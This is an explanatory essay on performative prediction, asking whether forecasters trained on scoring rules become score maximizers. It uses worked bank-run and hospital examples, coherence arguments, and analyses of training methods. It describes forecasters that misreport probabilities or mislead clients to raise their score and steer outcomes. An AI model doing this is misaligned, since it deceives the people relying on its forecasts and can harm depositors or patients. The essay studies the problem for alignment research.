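# Whether trained forecasters become maximizers of their own score

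## What would it mean for a forecaster to maximize its own score?

A forecaster is a trained computer system that gives probabilities for events, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 4% chance that a certain bank fails within the year. To train it, developers ask it about events whose outcomes they know, score each probability against what happened, and adjust the system to raise its scores. Some developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to forecast world events in this way.

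The method assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts, but forecasts often do, because people act on them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a predicted recession that unsettles investors and so hurts the economy. In such cases the forecast influences its own score, and a forecast that changes the event may score higher than one that describes it honestly. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training would produce a system that gives such forecasts. Some think it likely, while others expect training to instill skills and habits that scored well in the past, without a drive toward the score itself.

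### Scoring a forecast

A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write p for the forecast and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. With a minus sign, so that higher is better, the score is

S(p, y) = −(p − y)²

A forecast of 90% earns −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% earns −0.25 either way.

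Suppose the event has probability q and the forecast has no effect on it. The expected score is then

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]
= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

Only the first term contains p, and it reaches its maximum of zero at p = q, so a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting honestly. If the chance is 70%, a report of 70% has an expected score of −0.21, a report of 90% has −0.25, and a report of 100% has −0.30.

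Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. One of many such rules is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that language models already train on this score, since it is the usual training loss with the sign reversed.

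The leftover term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and zero for a certain event. If the forecast cannot affect the event, this term is constant and makes no difference to what the forecaster should report. Most work on scoring rules takes for granted that the forecast has no such effect. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found this assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who required that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

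### A bank that reacts to its forecast

Now drop the assumption. A widely read forecaster publishes a probability p that a certain bank will fail. Depositors see it, some of them withdraw their money, and the chance of failure becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The chance of failure is 30% when the forecast is zero, and it rises by five points for every ten points added to the forecast. Substituting f(p) for q in the expected score cancels the squared terms and leaves −(0.3 − 0.1p), which rises steadily with p.

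| Forecast p | Chance of failure f(p) | Squared error (p − f)² | Unpredictability f(1 − f) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

One forecast in the table, 60%, matches the chance of failure after it is published. This is the self-consistent forecast, which the literature calls a fixed point, and it is the natural standard of honesty here because a reader can rely on the number. But the forecast with the highest expected score, which the literature calls "performatively optimal", is 100%. Compared with 60%, it loses 0.04 in accuracy and gains 0.08 in predictability. Publishing 100% instead of 60% also raises the chance of failure from 60% to 80%, which the forecast still overstates by 20 points.

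Maximizing the expected Brier score favours whichever outcome the forecast can make more predictable, whether that outcome is good or bad. For a slightly sounder bank, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast is 40%, again with a score of −0.24, but the expected score is now −(0.2 + 0.1p), which falls as p rises. The best report is therefore 0%, which calms the depositors, lowers the chance of failure to 20%, and scores −0.20. This forecaster also misinforms the public, but the bank is better off for it.

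### How general the problem is

The effect does not depend on the bank's particular numbers. The error term is a square that equals zero at a self-consistent forecast, so moving the forecast slightly barely reduces accuracy. The unpredictability term changes in direct proportion to the move, at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the strength of the readers' response. A small step in one direction or the other must therefore raise the score, unless readers do not respond at all or the probability is exactly 50%.

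Chan (2022) worked this out for two kinds of response in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. In the "drift" model, the chance moves part of the way from its original value toward the forecast. The bank example fits this model, with an original chance of 60% and a drift of one half. A forecaster scores best by forecasting too high when the original chance is above 50% and too low when it is below 50%. For an event at 60%, Chan's formula, without the penalties for misreporting that Chan also studies, puts the best Brier forecast at about 61% when the drift is 0.1, 63% when it is 0.2, 80% when it is 0.4, and 100% when it is 0.5. A forecaster with a small audience therefore has little to gain from misreporting, but in this linear model the distortion grows much faster than the drift.

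Chan's other model, "reversion", covers readers who react against a confident forecast. For example, when a candidate seems certain to win, supporters stay at home and the race tightens. This reverses the distortion, and the best forecast is less extreme than the event's original chance because a more extreme one would make the result harder to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule does not solve this problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty has a better expected score than any other report when the forecast cannot affect the event. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 100%, they construct a world in which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but a different forecast scores higher. They start from a world where the event's probability always equals the forecast, so the forecaster can choose any probability. Under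 a strictly proper rule, the expected score for honest forecasts is a strictly convex function of the probability, so from any interior point it rises in at least one direction, and some other forecast scores higher. They then weaken the readers' response slightly, so that only the original forecast still matches the resulting probability exactly. This changes the scores so little that the other forecast still scores higher. A companion theorem shows that the mismatch is typical. If one draws the readers' response at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is both self-consistent and score-maximizing.

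The size of the mismatch depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues give a bound: the best forecast can miss the resulting chance by at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the bank example, that limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual miss is 20. The logarithmic score produces a smaller mismatch because its penalty for a forecast of 100% is unlimited if the bank survives. Under that rule, the best forecast for the bank is about 82%, which produces a chance of about 71%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly drawn linear responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the forecast probabilities and the resulting ones. These are toy models, and nobody knows the response curve for a real forecast about a real bank.

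Real responses may also have several self-consistent forecasts. If the response curve has no jumps, it must meet the line on which forecast and chance are equal at least once, and it may meet it more than once. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the result that at least one self-consistent forecast exists to 1954, when the economists Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Simon were answering claims that correct public prediction of social events was impossible. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% each score −0.09, while 60% scores −0.24. The highest score goes to a forecast of 100%, which is not self-consistent. It produces a run with probability 94.6% and scores about −0.05. Heitzig's concern is that even a system restricted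 to self-consistent forecasts would have to choose one, and that choice is a way to steer events. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a range fully determined by a rule set in advance.

A forecaster can also raise its expected score by giving a false forecast for an option the client then rejects, so that no one can check it against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work on decision markets. A client asks for the chance of success of two options and will take whichever looks better. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the client takes the first option and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If it instead reports 20% for the first option and an honest 25% for the second, the client takes the second and the expected score rises to about −0.19, while the client's chance of success is halved.

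Several fixes have been proposed in theory. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that special scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the probability that results from making it. But these rules penalize the same small misreport far more heavily in some parts of the probability scale than in others, which would make them awkward to train on. No rule can achieve this closeness for questions with three or more outcomes. Boeken and colleagues propose grading only the forecast's error, by estimating the unpredictability term from outcomes and removing it from the score. Their estimator needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, but a question such as whether a particular bank will fail provides only one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) deals with forecasts that guide a client's choice, and uses zero-sum competition between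 forecasters to remove the incentive to mislead.

All these results concern which forecast scores highest, and we can infer little from them about which forecast a trained system would give. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume a forecaster that chooses its report to maximize its expected score and knows how the world will respond. Chan also assumes an expert that maximizes expected reward. Because these proofs assume a maximizer, they are not evidence that training produces one.

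### Three claims under one phrase

Someone who says that a forecaster "maximizes its score" may mean only that it scored well in training. They may also mean that it is a score maximizer, a system that would give the score-maximizing forecast in new situations too, regardless of how it works internally. Or they may mean that it is a score-seeker, a system that represents its score, or the grader that assigns it, and uses its beliefs about them to guide its answers. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

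A good training record does not show that a system is a score maximizer. Suppose developers train two forecasters on ten thousand events that no forecast could have influenced. The first always gives the self-consistent forecast, and the second always gives the score-maximizing one. These forecasts are the same on every training question because the response curve is flat, so the systems earn identical scores and training does not favor either. Their answers differ only when someone asks about the bank, where the first answers 60% and the second 100%.

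A system can also be a score maximizer without being a score-seeker. Chan's formula gives an example. Suppose a forecaster works out the self-consistent probability c and the strength b of the readers' response, and then always shifts its forecast from c, away from 50%, by b(2c − 1)/(2 − 4b), stopping at 0 or 100%. For every event that drifts as the bank does, with b below one half, this rule gives the forecast with the highest Brier score. If c is 60% and b is 0.4, the rule gives a forecast of 80%. The forecaster follows this rule without representing a score or a grader.

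Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, allows for the same possibility in reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and says such an agent need not explicitly represent reward. Score-seeking, by contrast, is a claim about what the forecaster represents internally. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define its counterpart, reward-seeking, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They also note that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of reward.

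The two kinds of system respond differently to news about the grader. Suppose the bank's forecaster comes to believe that its grader has switched from the Brier score to the logarithmic score. A competent score-seeker that had been forecasting 100% should drop to about 82%, while a system with a fixed shading habit would keep forecasting 100%. It makes no difference to the depositors which system published the 100%, but it matters to the developers because a belief about the grader and a habit of shading need different remedies and will probably carry over to new situations differently.

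Score-seeking does not guarantee the maximum score either. A score-seeker that wrongly believes nobody reads its forecasts will see no reason to report anything but its honest forecast, and one that misunderstands its grader will pursue the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of input. A model might reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

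A test of behaviour is enough, at least in principle, to identify score maximizing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes one. The tester tells a model that people will try to carry out whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then asks again, but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments with easily predicted results only when told that people will act on its answer, that would suggest it takes its own influence into account. It would not show whether the model has any notion of a score.

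### The dispute

Some people expect trained forecasters to become score maximizers because accounting for their own influence can improve their scores. A forecaster that does this correctly never has a lower expected score than one that ignores its influence, since it can always give the honest forecast. On this view, a system that is capable enough and pursues accuracy consistently enough will eventually use its influence to make its forecasts more accurate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this a natural worry before they answer it. Turner, by contrast, holds that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these need not be about reward at all. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that such a process might produce many competing rules of thumb, each active in its own context, with no single quantity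 that the whole system maximizes. Such a forecaster might be very good at using base rates and discounting rumours, yet have no tendency to cause a bank's failure by predicting it, because training never rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that if training never selects a forecaster for the consequences of its published forecasts, nothing pushes it toward steering them. Their answer covers only training that meets this condition, which developers can break without meaning to. According to the same paper, merely choosing between versions of a forecaster by their errors after deployment would bring back the pressure to steer.

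## Does consistency push a forecaster toward maximizing its score?

The expectation that a capable forecaster will end up maximizing its score relies on a broader argument about agents, which AI safety researchers call the coherence argument. It has four steps.

1. If an agent's choices are inconsistent, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. If its choices are consistent, it behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity, which economists call utility.
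3. Capable systems shed the inconsistencies that others could exploit.
4. Capable systems therefore come to look like maximizers of expected utility.

To apply to forecasters, the argument needs a fifth step showing that the utility a forecaster appears to maximize is its score. The other four steps don't show this, even if they all hold. The word "consistent" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a forecaster's probabilities or its preferences, and the mathematics of the two cases is quite different.

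### Consistent probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bank will fail and also a 60% chance that it will not. If the bank fails, the two answers get Brier scores of −0.16 and −0.36, for a total of −0.52. If the bank survives, the two scores swap and the total is the same. Answering 50% to both questions would have scored −0.50 in either case, so the forecaster is certain to lose 0.02 by being inconsistent. We can work this out without knowing anything about the bank.

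In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) call a set of forecasts coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. They proved that, under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible outcome, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way.

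For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. If we plot the two answers as a point, the possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, moving there reduces the squared distance to each corner by the squared length of the move, which is 0.02.

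Inconsistency can lower the score much more when one event contains another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that the bank fails by June but only 55% that it fails by December, numbers taken from Predd and colleagues. Its total score is −1.105 if the bank fails in the autumn, against −0.37 for a coherent forecaster that said 60% and 90%. The coherent forecaster also scores about 0.035 higher if the bank fails before June or not at all.

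The idea goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who distinguished two senses of coherence, according to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014). In the sense just described, forecasts are coherent if no rival set has a better Brier score whatever happens. The other sense treats forecasts as prices for bets and requires that no finite collection of those bets guarantees a loss.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the betting sense of consistency into a test for language models, measuring an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. By their formula, saying 60% for an event and 60% for its negation is worth about four cents to the trader for each dollar the market maker puts up. Across ten kinds of check, the more consistent of the 2024 models they tested also tended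 to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, but there was little correlation for others.

They then tried to make forecasts more accurate by making them consistent. Their program asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. This made the model more consistent on the checks it targeted but not on others, and the forecasts were no more accurate. The models are old now, but the failure isn't surprising. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, changing both to 50% improves its score by 0.02 whatever happens, but the true probabilities may be 5% and 95%.

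All of this constrains the forecaster's numbers but not its aims. A printed table of probabilities can be perfectly coherent without trying to do anything.

The dominance result also compares scores with the outcome held fixed, so it is a poor guide when the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose developers score the forecaster on both questions about the bank, but depositors read only its forecast of failure. As before, the chance of failure is 30% plus half that forecast. The highest-scoring pair of answers is now 100% for failure and 20% for survival, which add up to 120%. The 100% forecast raises the chance of failure to 80%, and the survival forecast matches the remaining 20%. The expected total score is −0.36, and no pair that adds up to 100% does better than −0.40.

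The theorem still holds here. Answers of 90% and 10% would beat this incoherent pair by 0.02 whether the bank failed or survived. But publishing 90% instead of 100% lowers the chance of failure to 75%, which makes the outcome harder to predict, and the expected total score drops to −0.42. In this case, pressure to make the probabilities consistent would push the forecaster away from maximizing its score.

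### Consistent preferences

The coherence argument is mainly about preferences. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the classical theorem, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
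- **Transitivity:** its preferences never run in a cycle.
- **Continuity:** small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- **Independence:** mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

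Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where the sums run over the outcomes ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses fruit to show how inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and less money. Levine infers that competition may, over time, favour agents that we can model as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them to.

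The first two steps of the argument are weaker than they look. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. According to the essay, none of the results that AI safety writers usually cite shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards. The "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The Complete Class Theorem rules out some inferior strategies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

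The remaining arguments rely on particular sequences of trades and need extra assumptions. They are weakest on completeness. An agent might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg. It then has a gap in its preferences and is not simply indifferent. It might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing.

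An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid trades that leave it worse off by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The essay argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the trades in advance and it can reason backward from later choices. Because the agent's preferences are incomplete, no utility function represents them. A forecaster could also have incomplete preferences. In a bank run where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, it might not rank the three, even though their scores differ.

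Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that even if a capable system maximizes some utility function, we can't infer anything about its behaviour from that, because every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the system does in exactly those circumstances, and 0 to everything else. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out a version of the objection in which even a creature that only twitches on the ground is a perfect maximizer. Paying to go in a circle need not be a mistake either, since a traveller who buys a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home may have wanted to visit.

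A forecaster that answers 37% to every question is also maximizing something, by the same construction. The coherence argument can rule out such cases only by assuming that the system cares about outcomes, such as how much money it ends up with or how high its score is, which the theorem cannot establish.

Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks people conclude too much from it. Even if consistency rules out no behaviour, it may still make some behaviours more likely than others. And a system isn't consistent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, since consistency depends on the preferences the system actually has.

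Grace imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user is now paying $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one choice to the next, both it and its developers have a reason to fix this inconsistency. A rival without the flaw also has an advantage over it.

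Grace guesses that a system repaired in this way will be much like it was before, but with less internal conflict and wasted effort, so it will pursue its aims more forcefully. Grace also expects that few systems will end up wanting an elaborate series of twitches for its own sake.

Nobody knows how strong this force is. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, a system will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent, and it can alter its own preferences. A forecaster that answers one question at a time and cannot modify itself meets few of these conditions. Its developers are better able to correct it, but they are more likely to notice probabilities that don't add up than a conflict among its preferences, if it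 has preferences at all.

If, as Grace guesses, a repaired system resembles its former self, then consistency amplifies the tendencies it already had. A forecaster that partly maximized its score would do so more thoroughly, but a mostly honest forecaster would become more reliably honest.

### Predictors that are already consistent

Some AI safety writers go further and argue that a system trained to predict will move away from goals about the world as it becomes more consistent. They start from an ideal predictor, which only narrows down its predictions based on its input. It can predict the words of someone making a fortune or someone losing one, and it has no preference between the two. It still satisfies the axioms, because it maximizes a utility function over its own outputs given its inputs.

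On this account, the ideal predictor makes each prediction without regard to the next and does not have the goal of predicting well. A system with that goal might bias an early prediction to make later ones easier. Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce surprise, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. Perception changes beliefs to fit the world, which is all the ideal predictor does, and action changes the world to fit a goal. An agent that used its own predictions as the goal would seek out the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room. A forecaster that publishes 100% and so makes a bank's fate more predictable acts in much the same way.

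Suppose an agent prefers state A of the world to state B, B to C, and C to A. Its preferences give it no basis for choosing which of the three to give up, since otherwise there would be no cycle. It could drop one anyway and rank the states in a fixed order. Or it could do what proponents call conditionalizing, which is to stop caring about the states as such and adopt a set of rules: offered A or B, choose A; offered B or C, choose B; offered C or A, choose C. It then behaves as before, and a trader can still charge it for trading around the cycle. But its preferences are now about what to do in each situation, and they no longer conflict.

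People would find it hard to conditionalize their preferences about the world, because these are so entangled that converting one would mean converting others too. But most of what a model trained on prediction has learned already takes the form "given this input, that output", and a single goal about the world would conflict with a great many of these rules. If the process that removes inconsistencies favours simple changes, the easiest one for such a model is to conditionalize further.

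Broad training strengthens the case that a predictor won't form preferences about the world. A predictor might learn from games of both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for keeping pieces carried over from chess to antichess, the predictions would get worse and training would weaken the preference. With thousands of kinds of text, hardly any preference about the world would improve predictions on all of them. Proponents call the resulting system goal-agnostic, meaning that it can't be described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world.

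This is a plausible account of prediction in general, but it is weakest for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Training can suppress a leaked chess preference because the preference makes predictions worse. But when several forecasts are self-consistent, a preference for one of them need not conflict with anything else the predictor has learned. Proponents acknowledge this, and for such cases they define the ideal predictor, roughly, as one that answers as if it did not know that the outcome depended on its own output. In the bank example, most of the dispute is about whether training produces a forecaster that behaves this way.

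Proponents also concede that outside competition could undo the effect. An agent that makes its cyclic preferences conditional is consistent but still loses money each time it goes around the cycle. If systems compete for resources, those that keep their resources will outlast it. A goal-agnostic system also does badly in such a contest because it makes no effort to preserve itself. Competition could also act on a larger program built around a predictor. If someone tried many versions of the program and kept the most successful, the combined system might acquire goals that the predictor lacks. In these cases the pressure comes from what the competition rewards rather than from consistency, since the losing systems may have been just as consistent as the winners.

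### Two consistent policies for the bank

In the original bank example, where the forecaster publishes a single number, 60% is the self-consistent forecast and 100% has the highest expected score. A forecaster that ranks 0%, 60%, 80% and 100% by how closely each matches the chance of failure that results from publishing it would put 60% first, then 80%, 100% and 0%. A score maximizer would put 100% first, then 80%, 60% and 0%.

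The honest forecaster and the score maximizer both rank forecasts without gaps or cycles. If p is the forecast and f(p) is the resulting chance of failure, the honest forecaster maximizes −(p − f(p))² and the score maximizer maximizes −(0.3 − 0.1p). Both can rank lotteries over forecasts by averaging these values, so both satisfy all four axioms. No trader could lead either one through a series of trades, each of which it prefers, that ends where it started.

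Betting would, if anything, favour honesty. Suppose each forecaster had to trade at its published odds. The score maximizer would pay $1 for a contract that pays $1 if the bank fails. Since the chance of failure is only 80%, it would lose 20 cents on average, while the honest forecaster would break even. The coherence argument depends on a guaranteed loss, which this isn't, and a forecaster that could refuse the trade would lose nothing. Still, the example doesn't support the idea that avoiding exploitation leads to score maximizing.

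Finally, consider a forecaster that really is inconsistent. Choosing between two forecasts at a time, it prefers 60% to 100%, 100% to 80%, and 80% to 60%. If it gives up its preference for 60% over 100%, its order becomes 100%, 80%, 60%, and it becomes a score maximizer. If it gives up its preference for 80% over 60%, it gives the honest forecast, 60%. If it gives up its preference for 100% over 80%, it chooses 80%, which is neither self-consistent nor score-maximizing. It could also keep all three preferences as separate rules, each applying only to its own pair of forecasts. Each of these changes removes the inconsistency, so which one occurs must depend on something else, such as the forecaster's existing habits and what its training rewarded.

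## Which kinds of training reward a forecast for changing the event?

Training adjusts a forecaster in many small steps. For the bank, training methods that include the forecast's effect on the outcome when calculating each step move the forecast toward 100%, which has the highest expected score. Methods that leave this effect out move it toward 60%, the self-consistent forecast. Developers can include the effect without meaning to.

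### Two ways to raise a score

When a published forecast changes slightly, its expected score changes for two reasons. The forecast is now closer to the event's chance or further from it, and the chance itself has moved because readers respond. As before, f(p) is the chance of the event once the forecast p is public, and f′(p) is the strength of the response. The expected score is

f(p)S(p, 1) + [1 − f(p)]S(p, 0)

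and for the Brier score its slope is

2[f(p) − p] + f′(p)[S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The accuracy part, 2[f(p) − p], is what the slope would be if the chance stayed fixed. It is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high. The influence part is the strength of the response multiplied by the forecaster's score if the event happens minus its score if the event does not. For the Brier score that difference is 2p − 1, so a forecaster that said more than 50% gains when the event becomes more likely.

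For the original bank, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the accuracy part is 0.6 − p and the influence part is p − 0.5.

| Forecast p | Accuracy part | Influence part | Slope of expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 50% | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 60% | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 80% | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 100% | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

A method that follows only the accuracy part raises any forecast below 60% and lowers any forecast above it. The two parts sum to a constant +0.1, so a method that follows both raises the forecast to 100%. For the sounder bank, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, following the accuracy part alone leads to a forecast of 40%. The two parts then sum to a constant −0.1, so following both leads to 0%.

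This treats the forecaster as a single adjustable number, published as the forecast for each of a long series of similar banks. In a neural network, the forecast depends on many parameters, and training multiplies the slope by the forecast's sensitivity to each one. An adjustment that helps on one question may then hurt on another, but each question still contributes the same two parts.

### Training on recorded outcomes

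If developers train a forecaster on banks whose fate they already know, its answers can't change what happened, so the response f′(p) is zero and the influence part disappears.

Reinforcement learning on past records, like supervised training on them, doesn't reward a forecast for changing the event. Suppose 60% of the banks in the records failed, and a forecaster trained by reinforcement tries answers of 60% and 100%. These answers score −0.24 and −0.40 on average, so training favours 60%. What the forecaster would do once depositors read its answers depends on how its learned behaviour generalises to a situation that was absent from training.

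If developers publish forecasts and then retrain on what followed, the forecasts influence the records used for training. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analysed the simplest version, called repeated risk minimization. The developers publish a forecaster's answers, collect the outcomes, replace the forecaster with whichever one would have scored best on those outcomes, and repeat. For the bank, each new forecast equals the failure rate that the last one produced. If the first forecast is 0%, the next four are 30%, 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%, and each round halves the remaining distance to 60%.

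This procedure leaves out the influence part, even though the forecasts affect the records, because each round takes the latest outcomes as given. It can stop only at a forecaster that scores at least as well as any other on the outcomes its own forecasts brought about. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecaster performatively stable. Treutlein and Hudson showed, in an essay on forecasting systems that affect what they predict, that under a strictly proper scoring rule a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

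Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth, curves upward strongly enough, and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single question under the Brier score, these conditions require only that the chance of the event move by less than a point for each one-point change in the forecast. The bank's chance moves by half a point, so it meets this requirement. They also showed that retraining may never converge if any of the conditions fails.

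An example in *Joint Scoring Rules* shows how much harm this can do. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster says 90%, they get the care and 20% of them die. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 20%, so they lose the care and 90% of them die. Further retraining keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold, because no self-consistent forecast exists. The score-maximizing forecast is exactly 70%, which denies all of these patients the care. It scores −0.13, whereas a forecast just above the threshold scores about −0.41.

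Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found that learning can still become stable in a weaker sense. Their result applies to "no-regret" learners, whose average score eventually matches or beats that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight for the same recorded outcomes. If developers choose at random among the successive models that such a learner produced, the mixture is stable, however strongly or abruptly people respond. It falls short of perfect stability by at most the learner's average regret. For gradient descent on a convex loss, that regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the guarantee does not cover them directly.

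In the hospital example, if a forecaster always reports the death rate so far, its forecast eventually hovers around 70%. The forecast is below the threshold for about five patients in seven, who go without the extra care, and 70% of all the patients die. The forecaster has no regret, meaning that no fixed forecast would have scored better on those records. Yet 70% is wrong for every patient, whose chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it.

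A stable forecast also need not score well. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives a class of problems in which the only stable point has the worst expected score of all. The same is true of a third bank, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining converges to 50%, an honest forecast with an expected score of −0.25. Every other forecast scores higher, up to −0.20 at 0% and 100%. A process that improves a forecaster against its data at every round therefore need not produce anything like a score maximizer.

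### Learning from live outcomes while treating them as fixed

Developers may also update a forecaster after every outcome instead of retraining it from scratch. In online supervised training, the forecaster publishes a probability p, the event happens or doesn't, and the training program computes how a slightly different p would have scored against that same outcome. Such an update has what AI researchers call a stop-gradient, because it treats the outcome as fixed even though the forecast helped bring it about.

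If the forecaster says 80%, the bank has a 70% chance of failing. A failure produces an upward push of 0.4, and a survival produces a downward push of 1.6. The average push is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.6 = −0.2, which is the accuracy part in the table. The forecast falls toward 60%, even though this lowers its expected score.

Treutlein and Hudson showed that, for any differentiable proper scoring rule, the average update is f(p) − p multiplied by a non-negative number that depends on the rule (always 2 for the Brier score). They also proved that average updates carry a forecast to a self-consistent one if it starts close enough and the steps are small enough. This requires that, at the self-consistent forecast, the multiplier is positive, f′(p) is below one, and the response curve and scoring rule are smooth. The proof does not cover updates from single noisy outcomes. For those, they rely on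 an analogous result from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, and they do not analyse whether training converges from every starting point.

Small steps are more stable than full retraining when readers react against a forecast. Suppose that near a self-consistent forecast of 50%, the event's chance falls by 1.5 points for each point added to the forecast. Full retraining from 52% gives 47%, then 54.5%, then about 43%, moving further from 50% each time. Small steps settle at 50%, because they only need f′(p) to be less than one, and here it is −1.5.

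The condition also determines which self-consistent forecast training reaches when there are several. In the bank run where 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, the response is stronger than one for one at 60% and weaker at the other two, so training moves the forecast away from 60%. A forecaster that starts at 55% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. The score doesn't affect which of the two it reaches, but an honest forecaster can still do the bank great harm simply because of where its training began.

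### Reinforcement on live outcomes

Policy-gradient training can reward a forecast for changing the event. The forecaster samples an answer and publishes it, and the training program makes that answer more likely in proportion to the score it earned. That score reflects any effect the answer had on the event, because the program scores each answer against the outcome that followed it. The program does not calculate how other answers would have scored against the same outcome.

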